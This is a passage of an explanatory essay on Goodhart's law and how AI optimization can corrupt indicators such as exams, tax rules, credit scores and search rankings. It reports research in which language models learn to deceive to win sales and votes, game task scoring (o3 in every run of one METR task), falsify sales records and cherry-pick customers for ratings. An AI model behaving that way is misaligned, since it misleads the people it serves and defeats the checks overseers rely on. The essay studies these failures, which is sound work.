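Answer length shows how this can happen. Suppose the longer answers in the reward model's training data are usually better. The model learns to reward length, which works until the chatbot writes answers far longer than any in that data. This is the extremal variety of Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues think it caused most of the fall. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own if the noise follows a bell curve, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

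### What made the damage larger or smaller

Better proxies withstood more optimization. As the reward models grew, β shrank smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The size of the chatbot mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger one gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the claim that abler AI must do more damage to indicators. In this experiment the damage depended on how far the search went, and the more capable system did not go further for the same amount of training. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao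 and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula for reinforcement learning to calculate the effect of metric revision. If developers divided the training into *k* equal stages and trained a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one, the true gain would increase by β*d* log *k*. This extra gain is larger when optimization goes further, but each added stage contributes less, so going from four stages to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last, and they did not test it. Revision would also leave the ordinary effect of noise unchanged.

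*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in newer methods that train a chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true improvement a proxy can support. They repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain is limited both by how hard the system searches and by how much information about the goal the comparisons contain. Searching harder helps only until the gain reaches the limit set by that information. After that, searching harder risks making the system's answers worse.

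The second limit rises very slowly. In the theory developed by Aouad and colleagues, it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The same thing happens when an employer picks the best of many applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a million is better than the best of a thousand, but the improvement is small relative to the increase in applicants. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, although a plain logarithm did equally well in some of them. The researchers have not yet tested it with human judges or on chatbots that training has changed.

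If social indicators behave in the same way, how much an exam can improve education is limited by how much it reveals about learning. A stronger optimizer cannot raise that limit, but it reaches it sooner and can go further past it. A ministry that responds with a longer, more careful exam will get some benefit, but it may need much more information for a modest improvement.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an AI system that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system brings about a catastrophe. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a disaster takes competence. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results, which matches the rise and fall in Gao's curve. But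 the theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Their result is a strong reason to keep revising objectives, but it doesn't show whether institutions will revise them quickly enough.

### Why rare, large errors matter most

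The gold score fell in these experiments, but strong optimization does not always lower the goal. Whether it does depends largely on the error in the proxy, meaning the difference between the score and what the score stands for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as:

*M* = *G* + ξ

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. They ask what happens to *G* among the cases with the very highest *M*. The answer depends on the tails of the error, which describe how common extremely large errors are. With thin tails, as in a bell curve, errors several times the usual size almost never occur. With heavy tails they are still rare, but common enough to matter.

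To get a very high score, a school needs high quality, a large error in its favour, or some of each. If the error has thin tails, enormous errors are so rare that the top scorers usually have good quality and a moderately large error. If the error has much heavier tails than quality does, an extreme score is most likely due to one enormous error, and the score is then almost useless for judging quality.

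For example, suppose a ministry looks for excellent schools by taking those that score above some cut-off. True quality follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ministry can choose between two indicators:

- The noisy indicator adds a random error to every school's score. The error follows a bell curve and varies as much as quality does.
- The clean indicator is exactly right for 999 schools in 1,000. The remaining school, whatever its quality, has found a trick that adds 60 points.

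The table shows how good the selected schools really are, in points above the average of all schools.

| Cut-off score (points above average) | True quality, noisy indicator | True quality, clean indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15 |
| 20 | 13 | 23 |
| 30 | 18 | 19 |
| 40 | 22 | 2 |

By the usual test, the clean indicator is far better. Its correlation with true quality is 0.98, against 0.71 for the noisy one, and it picks better schools at the lower cut-offs. At a cut-off of 40, however, nearly all the schools it selects are using the trick. (At still higher cut-offs their average quality recovers a little, because the trick in this example has a fixed size. With truly heavy tails there would always be rarer tricks worth even more points, and the average would sink towards that of an ordinary school.)

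Raising the cut-off is a simple way to model adding optimization power. Someone who tries ten ways to raise a score will probably never find a one-in-a-thousand trick, whereas software that tries a million will find it many times. An indicator may therefore work well for decades under human pressure and still fail when AI begins to optimize it, even though the indicator itself hasn't changed. This is probably the best argument that optimization power alone could spoil indicators that institutions have good reason to trust.

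El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. If both the goal and the measure's error follow bell curves, they find only a very weak effect, with the correlation among top scorers fading to zero extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers turns negative. For heavy-tailed cases, they give a rough rule for how selective an institution can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it should be no more selective than taking about the top half. With 0.99, it can select the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few social indicators are likely to approach.

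"Harmful" here means that the goal falls from the level it had reached. The mathematical post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that if the error is independent of the goal, even extreme selection does no worse on average than picking at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal, for instance if the worst schools cheat most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in such cases the damage can grow without limit.

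The post also explains where this kind of model is unrealistic. Real plans that score very highly tend to be more complicated, which makes them more consequential and harder to judge, so the error is probably not independent of the goal. Training an AI system also involves more than picking the best of many random candidates. A ministry therefore can't use the theory to determine whether its league table's errors are thin-tailed or heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are common where an algorithm changes the people it serves, as when a video site's recommendations alter what its users want to watch.

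One reader of the post noted that averaging enough independent ratings would thin the tails, but doubted that real raters are ever independent enough. Thinning the tails is another reason for an institution to follow Meyer and Gupta's advice to use several uncorrelated indicators, since a trick that adds 60 points to one of ten indicators raises their average by only six.

### Training AI to win customers, votes and attention

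Reward models are far from the indicators that companies and politicians care about. El and Zou (2025) came closer in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win sales, votes and engagement. They use the title to mean competitive success that comes with worse behaviour.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20, each with a different personality.

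El and Zou trained the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the models' messages for deception and other problems.

Training made the models win slightly more often. After the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version in social media, 53% in elections and 50.5% in sales, where 50% would mean no improvement. Llama won 52.4%, 54.9% and 55.9% respectively. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after that training.

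| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. The most striking result was a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article had reported at least 78.

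This is good evidence that a model can learn to deceive without being asked to, because some deceptive messages win, but it is weaker evidence that stronger optimizers deceive more. Models trained the second way won more contests on average than those trained the first way, but El and Zou found that the two kinds of training had similar effects on bad behaviour overall. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the smaller changes may also be chance, such as a rise to 2.6% in the share of sales pitches containing misrepresentation. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%.

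The simulated audience is another limitation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, income and similar facts, sales misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not rise on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They tested one result, the gain in sales, on real people, and it carried over. The participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the advantage in the simulation. It is less clear whether the incentive to deceive would also carry over, because real customers can look things up, return a product that isn't as described and stop trusting the seller.

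### Has powerful optimization been harmless before?

People have had powerful optimizers for a long time without disaster. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, intending to eat whatever the computer prescribed. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. The simplex algorithm proved very useful elsewhere, and sceptics expect that people will likewise try AI on everything, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there.

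The main reply is that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. He could review its plan before anyone followed it, whereas an AI system that sends messages or ranks videos can affect people before anyone has reviewed its choices. Its mistakes can also be much harder to see. Anyone can tell that a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar is wrong, but a reader has no reason to question a death toll of 80. The precedent still holds where a person checks each proposal before it takes effect and would recognise a bad one.

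The economist Robin Hanson disputed in 2019 the fear that more capable agents are worse for the people who employ them. Economists have studied in detail relationships in which the agent knows far more than the employer, such as those between doctors and patients or managers and owners. Their models do not generally predict that the employer's losses grow as the agent becomes more capable.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 and agreed that it doesn't predict such losses. But they didn't find it very reassuring, because in its models the agent is rarely far more capable than the employer, and the employer can usually enforce a contract. A ministry can punish a school for altering marks if it has thought of this and can detect it. If an AI system finds a way to raise scores that nobody at the ministry has imagined, the contract is unlikely to forbid it. Hanson's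 objection therefore puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

There are also reasons to doubt Christiano's claim that AI favours goals that are easy to measure. To hide police failures from every survey and journalist for years, a system would need to reason about as broadly as a person. People can follow vague instructions, so perhaps an equally capable AI could pursue "keep people safe" and not just "reduce complaints". Maximising a number also does not always bring success. A company that maximises this year's revenue may go bankrupt, and much economic growth comes from innovation, which is hard to measure.

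Christiano answered that a capable system may well understand what people want, but its developers still choose which system to use by trial and error. They can select only for results they can observe, and the system's understanding does not help them if they can't tell whether the system is acting on that understanding. He accepts that a system trained on measurable tasks might also learn to pursue the vaguer goals behind them, which would avert his scenario.

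The argument from bankruptcy is also weakest for institutions such as schools and job-training centres, where this dispute matters most. A company misled by a bad indicator eventually runs out of money, but these institutions depend on officials who may see little besides the indicator. They can therefore keep scoring well on it long after it has stopped meaning much.

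## What happens when gaming adapts faster than the rules?

An institution can tolerate powerful optimization of its indicator if it revises the indicator before the gaming does much harm. Speed therefore matters separately from optimization power. Bruce Schneier has made the best-known argument about this, with tax law as his main example.

### Tax loopholes at computer speed

In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier uses "hack" to mean any trick that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. Much tax avoidance fits that description. A company's taxable profit is a proxy for what it ought to pay, and companies game it by finding legal ways to lower it. Under a scheme called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", American technology firms assigned intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries and moved profits through Irish and Dutch companies to places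 with little or no tax. The loophole came from how several countries' laws interacted.

Finding such interactions takes skilled people a long time because American tax law, including its regulations and rulings, runs to about 70,000 pages. Schneier expected AI to change the speed, scale and scope of the search for loopholes, and he added sophistication to that list in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Harvard Kennedy School Magazine, 2023).

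- Speed: a search that takes people months or years could take days or even seconds.
- Scale: once a trick works, software can repeat it for anyone. A service called DoNotPay automated appeals against parking fines and helped overturn well over 100,000 of them.
- Scope: as AI makes more decisions about loans, parole and jobs, a trick that exploits it affects more of people's lives.
- Sophistication: AI can combine more rules than a person can keep in mind, for instance in a tax strategy that spans many countries.

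Legislatures are much slower. A 2017 American tax law contained an error that left some bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody defended the error, but Congress didn't correct it until December 2019. (Schneier's report wrongly describes it as still uncorrected in 2021.) The same law capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some people tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bills in 2017. The tax authority took only days to rule that most of these payments didn't count. It could act quickly because it didn't need a vote in Congress to interpret the law.

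Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, doubted that the tax authority could handle even dozens of new loopholes at once. The formula in the first section follows one indicator at a time, so it doesn't account for this limit. If accountants find four loopholes a year and the legislature has time to close five, no backlog builds up. If AI raises the number found to fifty, the backlog grows by 45 a year, even if each repair takes only a month once the legislature gets to it.

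Schneier returned to the subject in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), after AI models had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. He noted that software companies can fix their products in days, while countries generally take years to amend their tax codes. He was confident that the major investment banks were already secretly using AI to look for tax loopholes, though he offered no evidence. His example of slow repair is the carried interest loophole, which has survived for decades because lobbyists defend it. This is a weak example of the danger from AI, because the loophole is already well known and finding it faster would make no difference.

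People who repeat Schneier's 2021 argument often leave out its limit. To search for loopholes, an AI system needs rules in a form it can process and some feedback on how well its ideas work. Financial rules come close to meeting these conditions, but most human rules are ambiguous, and Schneier thought the ambiguity would protect them for a while. He called a world full of AI hackers "still a science-fiction problem". By *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), which he adapted from a talk that August, he thought such a world was starting to emerge.

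### Do the loopholes run out?

A backlog is temporary if the number of loopholes is limited. In a September 2026 blog post, Schneier predicted that AI would find more and more weaknesses in software, then fewer as fewer remained. Tax codes and other regulations might follow the same course.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how well AI finds loopholes in simulated regulations. They took 32 real sets of rules in which people had found loopholes that authorities later closed, and removed the fixes. They gave a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older rules, a role to play and a description of how its plans would be scored, but did not ask it to find loopholes. A second model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it, and training rewarded the plans that scored best. After every round, the system wrote a patch to block each trick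 that had worked and added it to the rules.

The trained model found tricks corresponding to 61% of the historical repairs. In one simulation, it played a traveller who wanted the cheapest fare. It suggested "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper flight that connects in the city she wants to visit and skips the last leg. It also suggested taking only hand luggage, since the airline would send a suitcase to the final stop, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings. This plan exploited gaps that nine of ten later amendments closed.

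The 61% overstates what training contributed, because the untrained model found 54% when it wrote a large number of plans without feedback. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. Liu and colleagues therefore also built 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes. The trained model found 52% of these loopholes, about the same as a simpler search method that involved no training. AI can evidently find loopholes in rules it has never seen, but this experiment doesn't show that training on rewards makes it much better at finding them.

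Liu and colleagues ran five of the real regulations for 100 rounds instead of 10. New loopholes kept appearing until the end, but most runs reached their highest scores early, and many later plans scored poorly. These plans often kept the old trick and changed its description to satisfy the patch, because the patch had banned a visible feature of the trick rather than what made it work. Making penalties up to 20 times as heavy delayed the first success but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found.

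The revision lag in this experiment was only one round, so slow revision can't explain why the gaming continued. The patches were shallow, however. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage, because their simulator leaves out most of what courts and regulators do. For example, a judge can disallow the same trick when it reappears under a new description.

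### Who leads and who follows

If quick repairs can fail, what does an institution gain from speed? *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) answers this with game theory. It models a decision-maker who judges people by a score and people who can alter what goes into that score. For example, a bank uses credit scores to judge applicants, and applicants open extra credit cards to improve theirs.

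In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, and the follower sees that move and chooses the reply that is best for itself (its best response). A sensible leader predicts that reply and chooses its move accordingly. Earlier research assumed that the bank always leads, by publishing a rule to which applicants respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues show that which side leads depends on how often each side updates.

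If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to experiment until they find emails that get through. The designer should therefore choose a filter that will still work after they have done so, which means the designer, who moves more slowly, leads. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, they gain little by beating the current filter, because it will soon be replaced. They have to choose emails that will do well after the filter has responded, so they lead and the designer follows.

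Following may sound like the weaker position, but it can be better for both sides. The simplest case is a bank that predicts how well people will repay by multiplying a credit measure by a weight. Without gaming, suppose the best weight is 1. Applicants can inflate the measure by up to 3 points, where a point is the standard deviation of the honest scores. If they all inflate it by *m* points, the bank's prediction error is smallest when

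weight = 1 / (1 + *m*²)

and the bank's prediction for each applicant rises by *m* times the weight. The table gives the results, with the error measured as half the average squared mistake, beyond what the bank could not have avoided anyway.

| Inflation (*m*) | Bank's best weight | Applicants' gain | Bank's added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
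| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

A fast bank lowers the weight it puts on the measure whenever it sees more inflation. Applicants do best to stop at 1 point, because beyond that they lose more from the lower weight than they gain from inflating further. With a slow bank, the weight stays fixed while applicants decide how much to inflate, so they inflate by the full 3 points. A slow bank that expects this sets the weight at 0.1. Applicants then gain 0.3, compared with 0.5 with a fast bank, and the bank's error is 0.45 instead of 0.25.

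But in this example, failing to expect gaming does more harm than updating slowly. If a slow bank leaves the weight at 1, applicants still inflate by 3 points and the error is 4.5, ten times as large as with the cautious weight. An institution that can't update faster than the gamers can still choose in advance a rule that withstands gaming, and here that brings most of the possible improvement. The drawback is that the bank must largely ignore a measure that would be very useful if people were honest.

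Tax law resists gaming partly through the principle of "substance over form", which lets a court look at what a transaction does and not only at how the parties describe it. According to a LessWrong post about whether we can rely on law, legal systems usually combine such principles with precise rules. The rules provide certainty in common situations, and the principles deal with odd ones case by case. A principle like substance over form would probably have stopped many of the reworded tricks in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but applying it takes time and leaves honest taxpayers less sure of what the law permits.

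Zrnic and colleagues find a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. In their version, only people who should get a "no" game the system. Neither side ever does worse when the decision-maker is faster. In simulations, both sides did better in some cases, mainly when people could change their scores a lot and few of them deserved a "yes". When gaming was difficult or most people deserved a "yes", it often made no difference which side was faster.

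### What the result depends on

These results hold only when one side updates much more often than the other, 100 or 200 times as often in the simulations. The people being scored must also learn from experience well enough to do about as well, on average, as they would have by sticking to the best single choice. And the decision-maker must know how fast they adapt and be free to choose its own pace. An online platform may meet this last condition, but a ministry that has to publish a syllabus a year ahead does not.

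The model also treats the people being scored as if they acted together. A single applicant can't affect the bank's weight, so it is in her interest to inflate by 3 points whatever the others do. The restraint that makes a fast bank better for everyone requires coordination, and thousands of strangers rarely coordinate. When people do coordinate, a fast and predictable rule-maker can give them something new to exploit. According to research that Zrnic and colleagues cite, drivers for ride-hailing apps have sometimes switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing software to react to the apparent shortage, and come back when fares had risen.

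The bank in the example also can't correct for score inflation by subtracting the same amount for everyone. English exam boards can do roughly that by raising grade boundaries, which may be why a simple annual adjustment works quite well for them. It would work less well if some schools gamed the exam much more than others.

A slow institution also has to find a rule that withstands gaming. In the method Zrnic and colleagues analyse, it tries a rule, waits for people to adapt, observes the result and then tries a slightly different rule. They prove that its average shortfall from the best rule shrinks as it tries more rules, but only in proportion to the fourth root of the number tried, so halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall takes 16 times as many. Schools need about three years to adapt to a new exam, so no ministry could work this way. Faster gaming would show the institution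 sooner how well each rule holds up, but it would still need more trials than pupils and teachers could tolerate.

### Changing the target before too much is lost

Gaming in these examples makes a measure inaccurate. Society can also lose when every measure is accurate but some important things aren't measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods and gives an AI system a target that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to take them from the goods the target leaves out.

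Suppose a town spends a budget of 40 on four goods, such as schools, clinics, parks and policing, and the benefit from each good is the square root of what the town spends on it. Each extra unit of spending on a good then adds less benefit than the one before. The best split is an even one, which gives each good 10 and produces a total benefit, or utility, of 4 × √10, about 12.6.

The town now tells an AI system to maximise the combined benefit from schools and clinics, the only two goods it measures. Under the even split, this score is 6.3. The system moves all the money to schools and clinics, 20 each, and the score rises to 8.9. Parks and policing get nothing, so the town's utility falls from 12.6 to 8.9, even though the score still accurately measures the benefit from schools and clinics.

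In this example utility can't fall below 8.9, because spending on a good can't go below zero and the measured goods still add to utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed, incomplete target can drive utility arbitrarily low under two conditions. Large enough changes in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, and at least one unmeasured good must be able to fall far enough. Replacing the square roots with logarithms would meet both conditions, because a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. Logarithms suit goods that people can't do without, such as clean water.

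They also show how changing the target can prevent the loss. At each review, the person works out which goods would benefit most from slightly more resources and makes those the new target. With square roots, these are the goods that have the least. Each small step then moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more.

The even split is already the best one, so suppose the town instead starts with 16 each for schools and clinics and 4 each for parks and policing, which gives a utility of 12.0. The town makes parks and policing the target, and the system takes equally from the other two goods. At each review, the town switches the target to whichever pair has less. If spending is ever equal, the town stops the system. The outcome depends on how much money the system can move between reviews.

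| Budget moved between reviews | Spending at first review | Utility at first review | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14, 14, 6, 6 | 12.4 | Even split at the third review (12.6) |
| 24 | 4, 4, 16, 16 | 12.0 | Spending swings back and forth (12.0 each time) |
| As much as possible | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 8.9 | Spending swings between extremes (8.9 each time) |

In the last row, the town revises its target at every review and always correctly chooses the goods it has neglected. It never recovers, because by the next review the system has always fully depleted the other two goods. This is perhaps the clearest theoretical case of a society that keeps revising its target and still falls behind. The same reviews would have led to the best possible result if the system had been slower.

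The theorem guarantees that a step improves matters only within some distance of the starting point, and the distance the system covers is its speed multiplied by the time between reviews. If AI moves resources twice as fast, the town must review its target twice as often to keep the same guarantee. A town that can't do so could limit how fast the system acts. It could also require the system to leave the unmeasured goods as they are, although that is difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

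The guarantee also assumes that the AI system doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy a park to improve a school trivially, the only safe decision would be to turn it off immediately. A more serious problem is that the person in the model can see the state of every good at each review, even the goods the target omits. Real institutions often leave a good out of their targets because they can't observe it well. A town that doesn't know its policing has deteriorated won't choose policing as its next target, even if it reviews its targets often.

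### Search engines, which revise constantly

Search engines are the best-known example of rule-makers that constantly revise their rules. They rank web pages with a formula meant to put the most useful first. A high rank brings visitors and money, so site owners study the formula and adapt their pages to it, and the search companies change it in response.

Janek Bevendorff, Matti Wiegmann, Martin Potthast and Benno Stein (2024) studied this contest in *Is Google Getting Worse?* For a year they sent 7,392 searches for product reviews to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo and examined the results. They paid particular attention to affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained such links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more optimized for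 search engines and more commercial, and showed signs of poorer writing.

The companies' updates did help, and Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. But the improvements after individual updates were mostly temporary, and the quality of the writing declined in all three search engines. Bevendorff and his colleagues concluded that the search engines seemed to be losing to spam. The study ended in 2023, when AI-written pages were less common than they are now, so people with fairly simple tools probably did most of this gaming.

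This history is evidence against the idea that fast revision is enough. It also shows why the assumption that gamers act together matters so much in the model by Zrnic and colleagues. Site owners facing a search engine that updates quickly might all gain from holding back, but they compete, and an owner who holds back alone loses visitors. But the study covers product reviews, where the rewards for gaming are unusually high, and Google objected that these do not represent search as a whole. The study also does not show what the results would have looked like without any updates. They might have been useless, in which case the updates achieved a lot even though much spam remained.

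In March 2024 Google introduced broader rules, including one against publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. This rule is harder to evade with new wording because it concerns the pages' purpose, not their style. In April Google announced that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, a figure outsiders can't check without the company's data. Another rule, against sites that rent out their reputation to unrelated advertisers, led the European Commission to open an investigation in November 2025 into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers. A company that changes its rules without consulting the people affected can act quickly, but may have to defend the change afterwards.

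Revision can also help the gamers directly. In software, AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which weakness a patch repairs, so attackers can use an update to learn how to break into computers that haven't installed it. Schneier agreed with Microsoft that the time available to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately". An institution that announces a new indicator a year in advance faces a similar problem, because anyone with a capable AI system then has a year to study it.

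### Does AI spread too slowly for this to matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They compare it with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around electric power, which took about 40 years. Organisations that adopt AI likewise have to reorganise work, retrain staff, decide who is responsible for errors and learn where the system fails. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most a few per cent of working hours, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

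If they are right, gaming will speed up only gradually wherever it depends on an organisation. A job-training centre that wanted to use AI to decide when to close trainees' files would have to connect the system to its records, get approval from managers and persuade caseworkers to follow its advice. Tax avoidance is partly similar. AI might find a loophole in an afternoon, but the company would still need legal opinions, new subsidiaries and a board willing to take the risk. In that case, institutions would have years to notice the change and prepare for it.

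Some gaming needs no such changes. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a text-generating program to write 1,000 comments for a government consultation on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The Belfer Center report recounts that officials accepted them as the views of real people until he identified them and asked for their removal. Officials who use such comments to judge public opinion had no warning from a slow spread of AI through organisations, because one person with a computer could produce them. A person who publishes thousands of product reviews or a pupil who has a chatbot write her coursework doesn't need an organisation to adopt AI either.

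Adoption can also be quick in an organisation that already depends on an optimizer. When Google improves the software that recommends YouTube videos, it installs the new version and the system optimizes for its target more effectively the same day, with no need to retrain thousands of caseworkers or redesign a factory.

Slow adoption of AI would delay the revision of indicators as well as the gaming of them. Unlike a pupil, an exam regulator that wants to use AI has to deal with procurement, staff training, legal responsibility and public trust. The argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore most reassuring about indicators that only large organisations can game, such as carmakers' emissions figures, and least reassuring about those that individuals can raise on their own but a public body has to revise.

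## What changes when many AI agents game an indicator in the same way?

One school that finds a way to game an exam barely moves the national average, and other schools may take years to copy it. If a thousand schools use the same AI system, they may all find the trick in the same week. This correlated behaviour could damage an indicator even if no AI system was better at optimizing it than a skilled person.

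### Why similar models find the same trick

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so when they get the same task and scoring rule, they tend to produce the same solution. Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so the copies' answers differ in detail, but if one solution is much more likely than the others, most copies will still produce it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes an extreme case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run of one research task. People who attempted METR's tasks also earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had used a comparable trick. A few had cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. On a broader set of tasks, o3 gamed only 0.7% of runs. METR thinks the rate may have been higher in the first set partly because o3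 could read the entire scoring program.

Models from different companies also have a lot in common, because developers train them on similar text and reward them for solving problems that software can grade. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from several companies in eight settings. In one, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and could game the rating by sending the link mostly to satisfied customers. In another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models, the one with extra training in reasoning gamed the score 32% to 170% more often than the other.

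In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a 2026 paper on how models learn to game their rewards, models of similar size from three families ended their training with gaming rates between 45% and 50%. Similar rates don't prove that the models used the same tricks. Thaman (2026), by contrast, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Two models that DeepSeek built on the same base but trained differently had rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. Schools may therefore game an exam to very different degrees if they use different models, but probably not if they use copies of the same one.

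### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared mistakes much more thoroughly than shared gaming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They did so 60% of the time in the first dataset and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers.

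Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also accounts for each model's confidence.

The pattern also appears in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

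Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These overlaps may have causes other than similar training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of small models that estimated unknown quantities, but notes that mistakes in the answer key could also produce shared errors. A multiple-choice question also has only a few wrong answers, whereas there may be many ways to game an exam. These studies therefore don't show how often two models would pick the same trick, but they make it unsafe to assume that different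 models act independently.

### What correlation does to an average

Suppose a ministry averages the scores of *N* schools. Each score contains an error with spread *s* (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two schools have correlation *r*. The variance of the average, which is the square of its spread, is then

*s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

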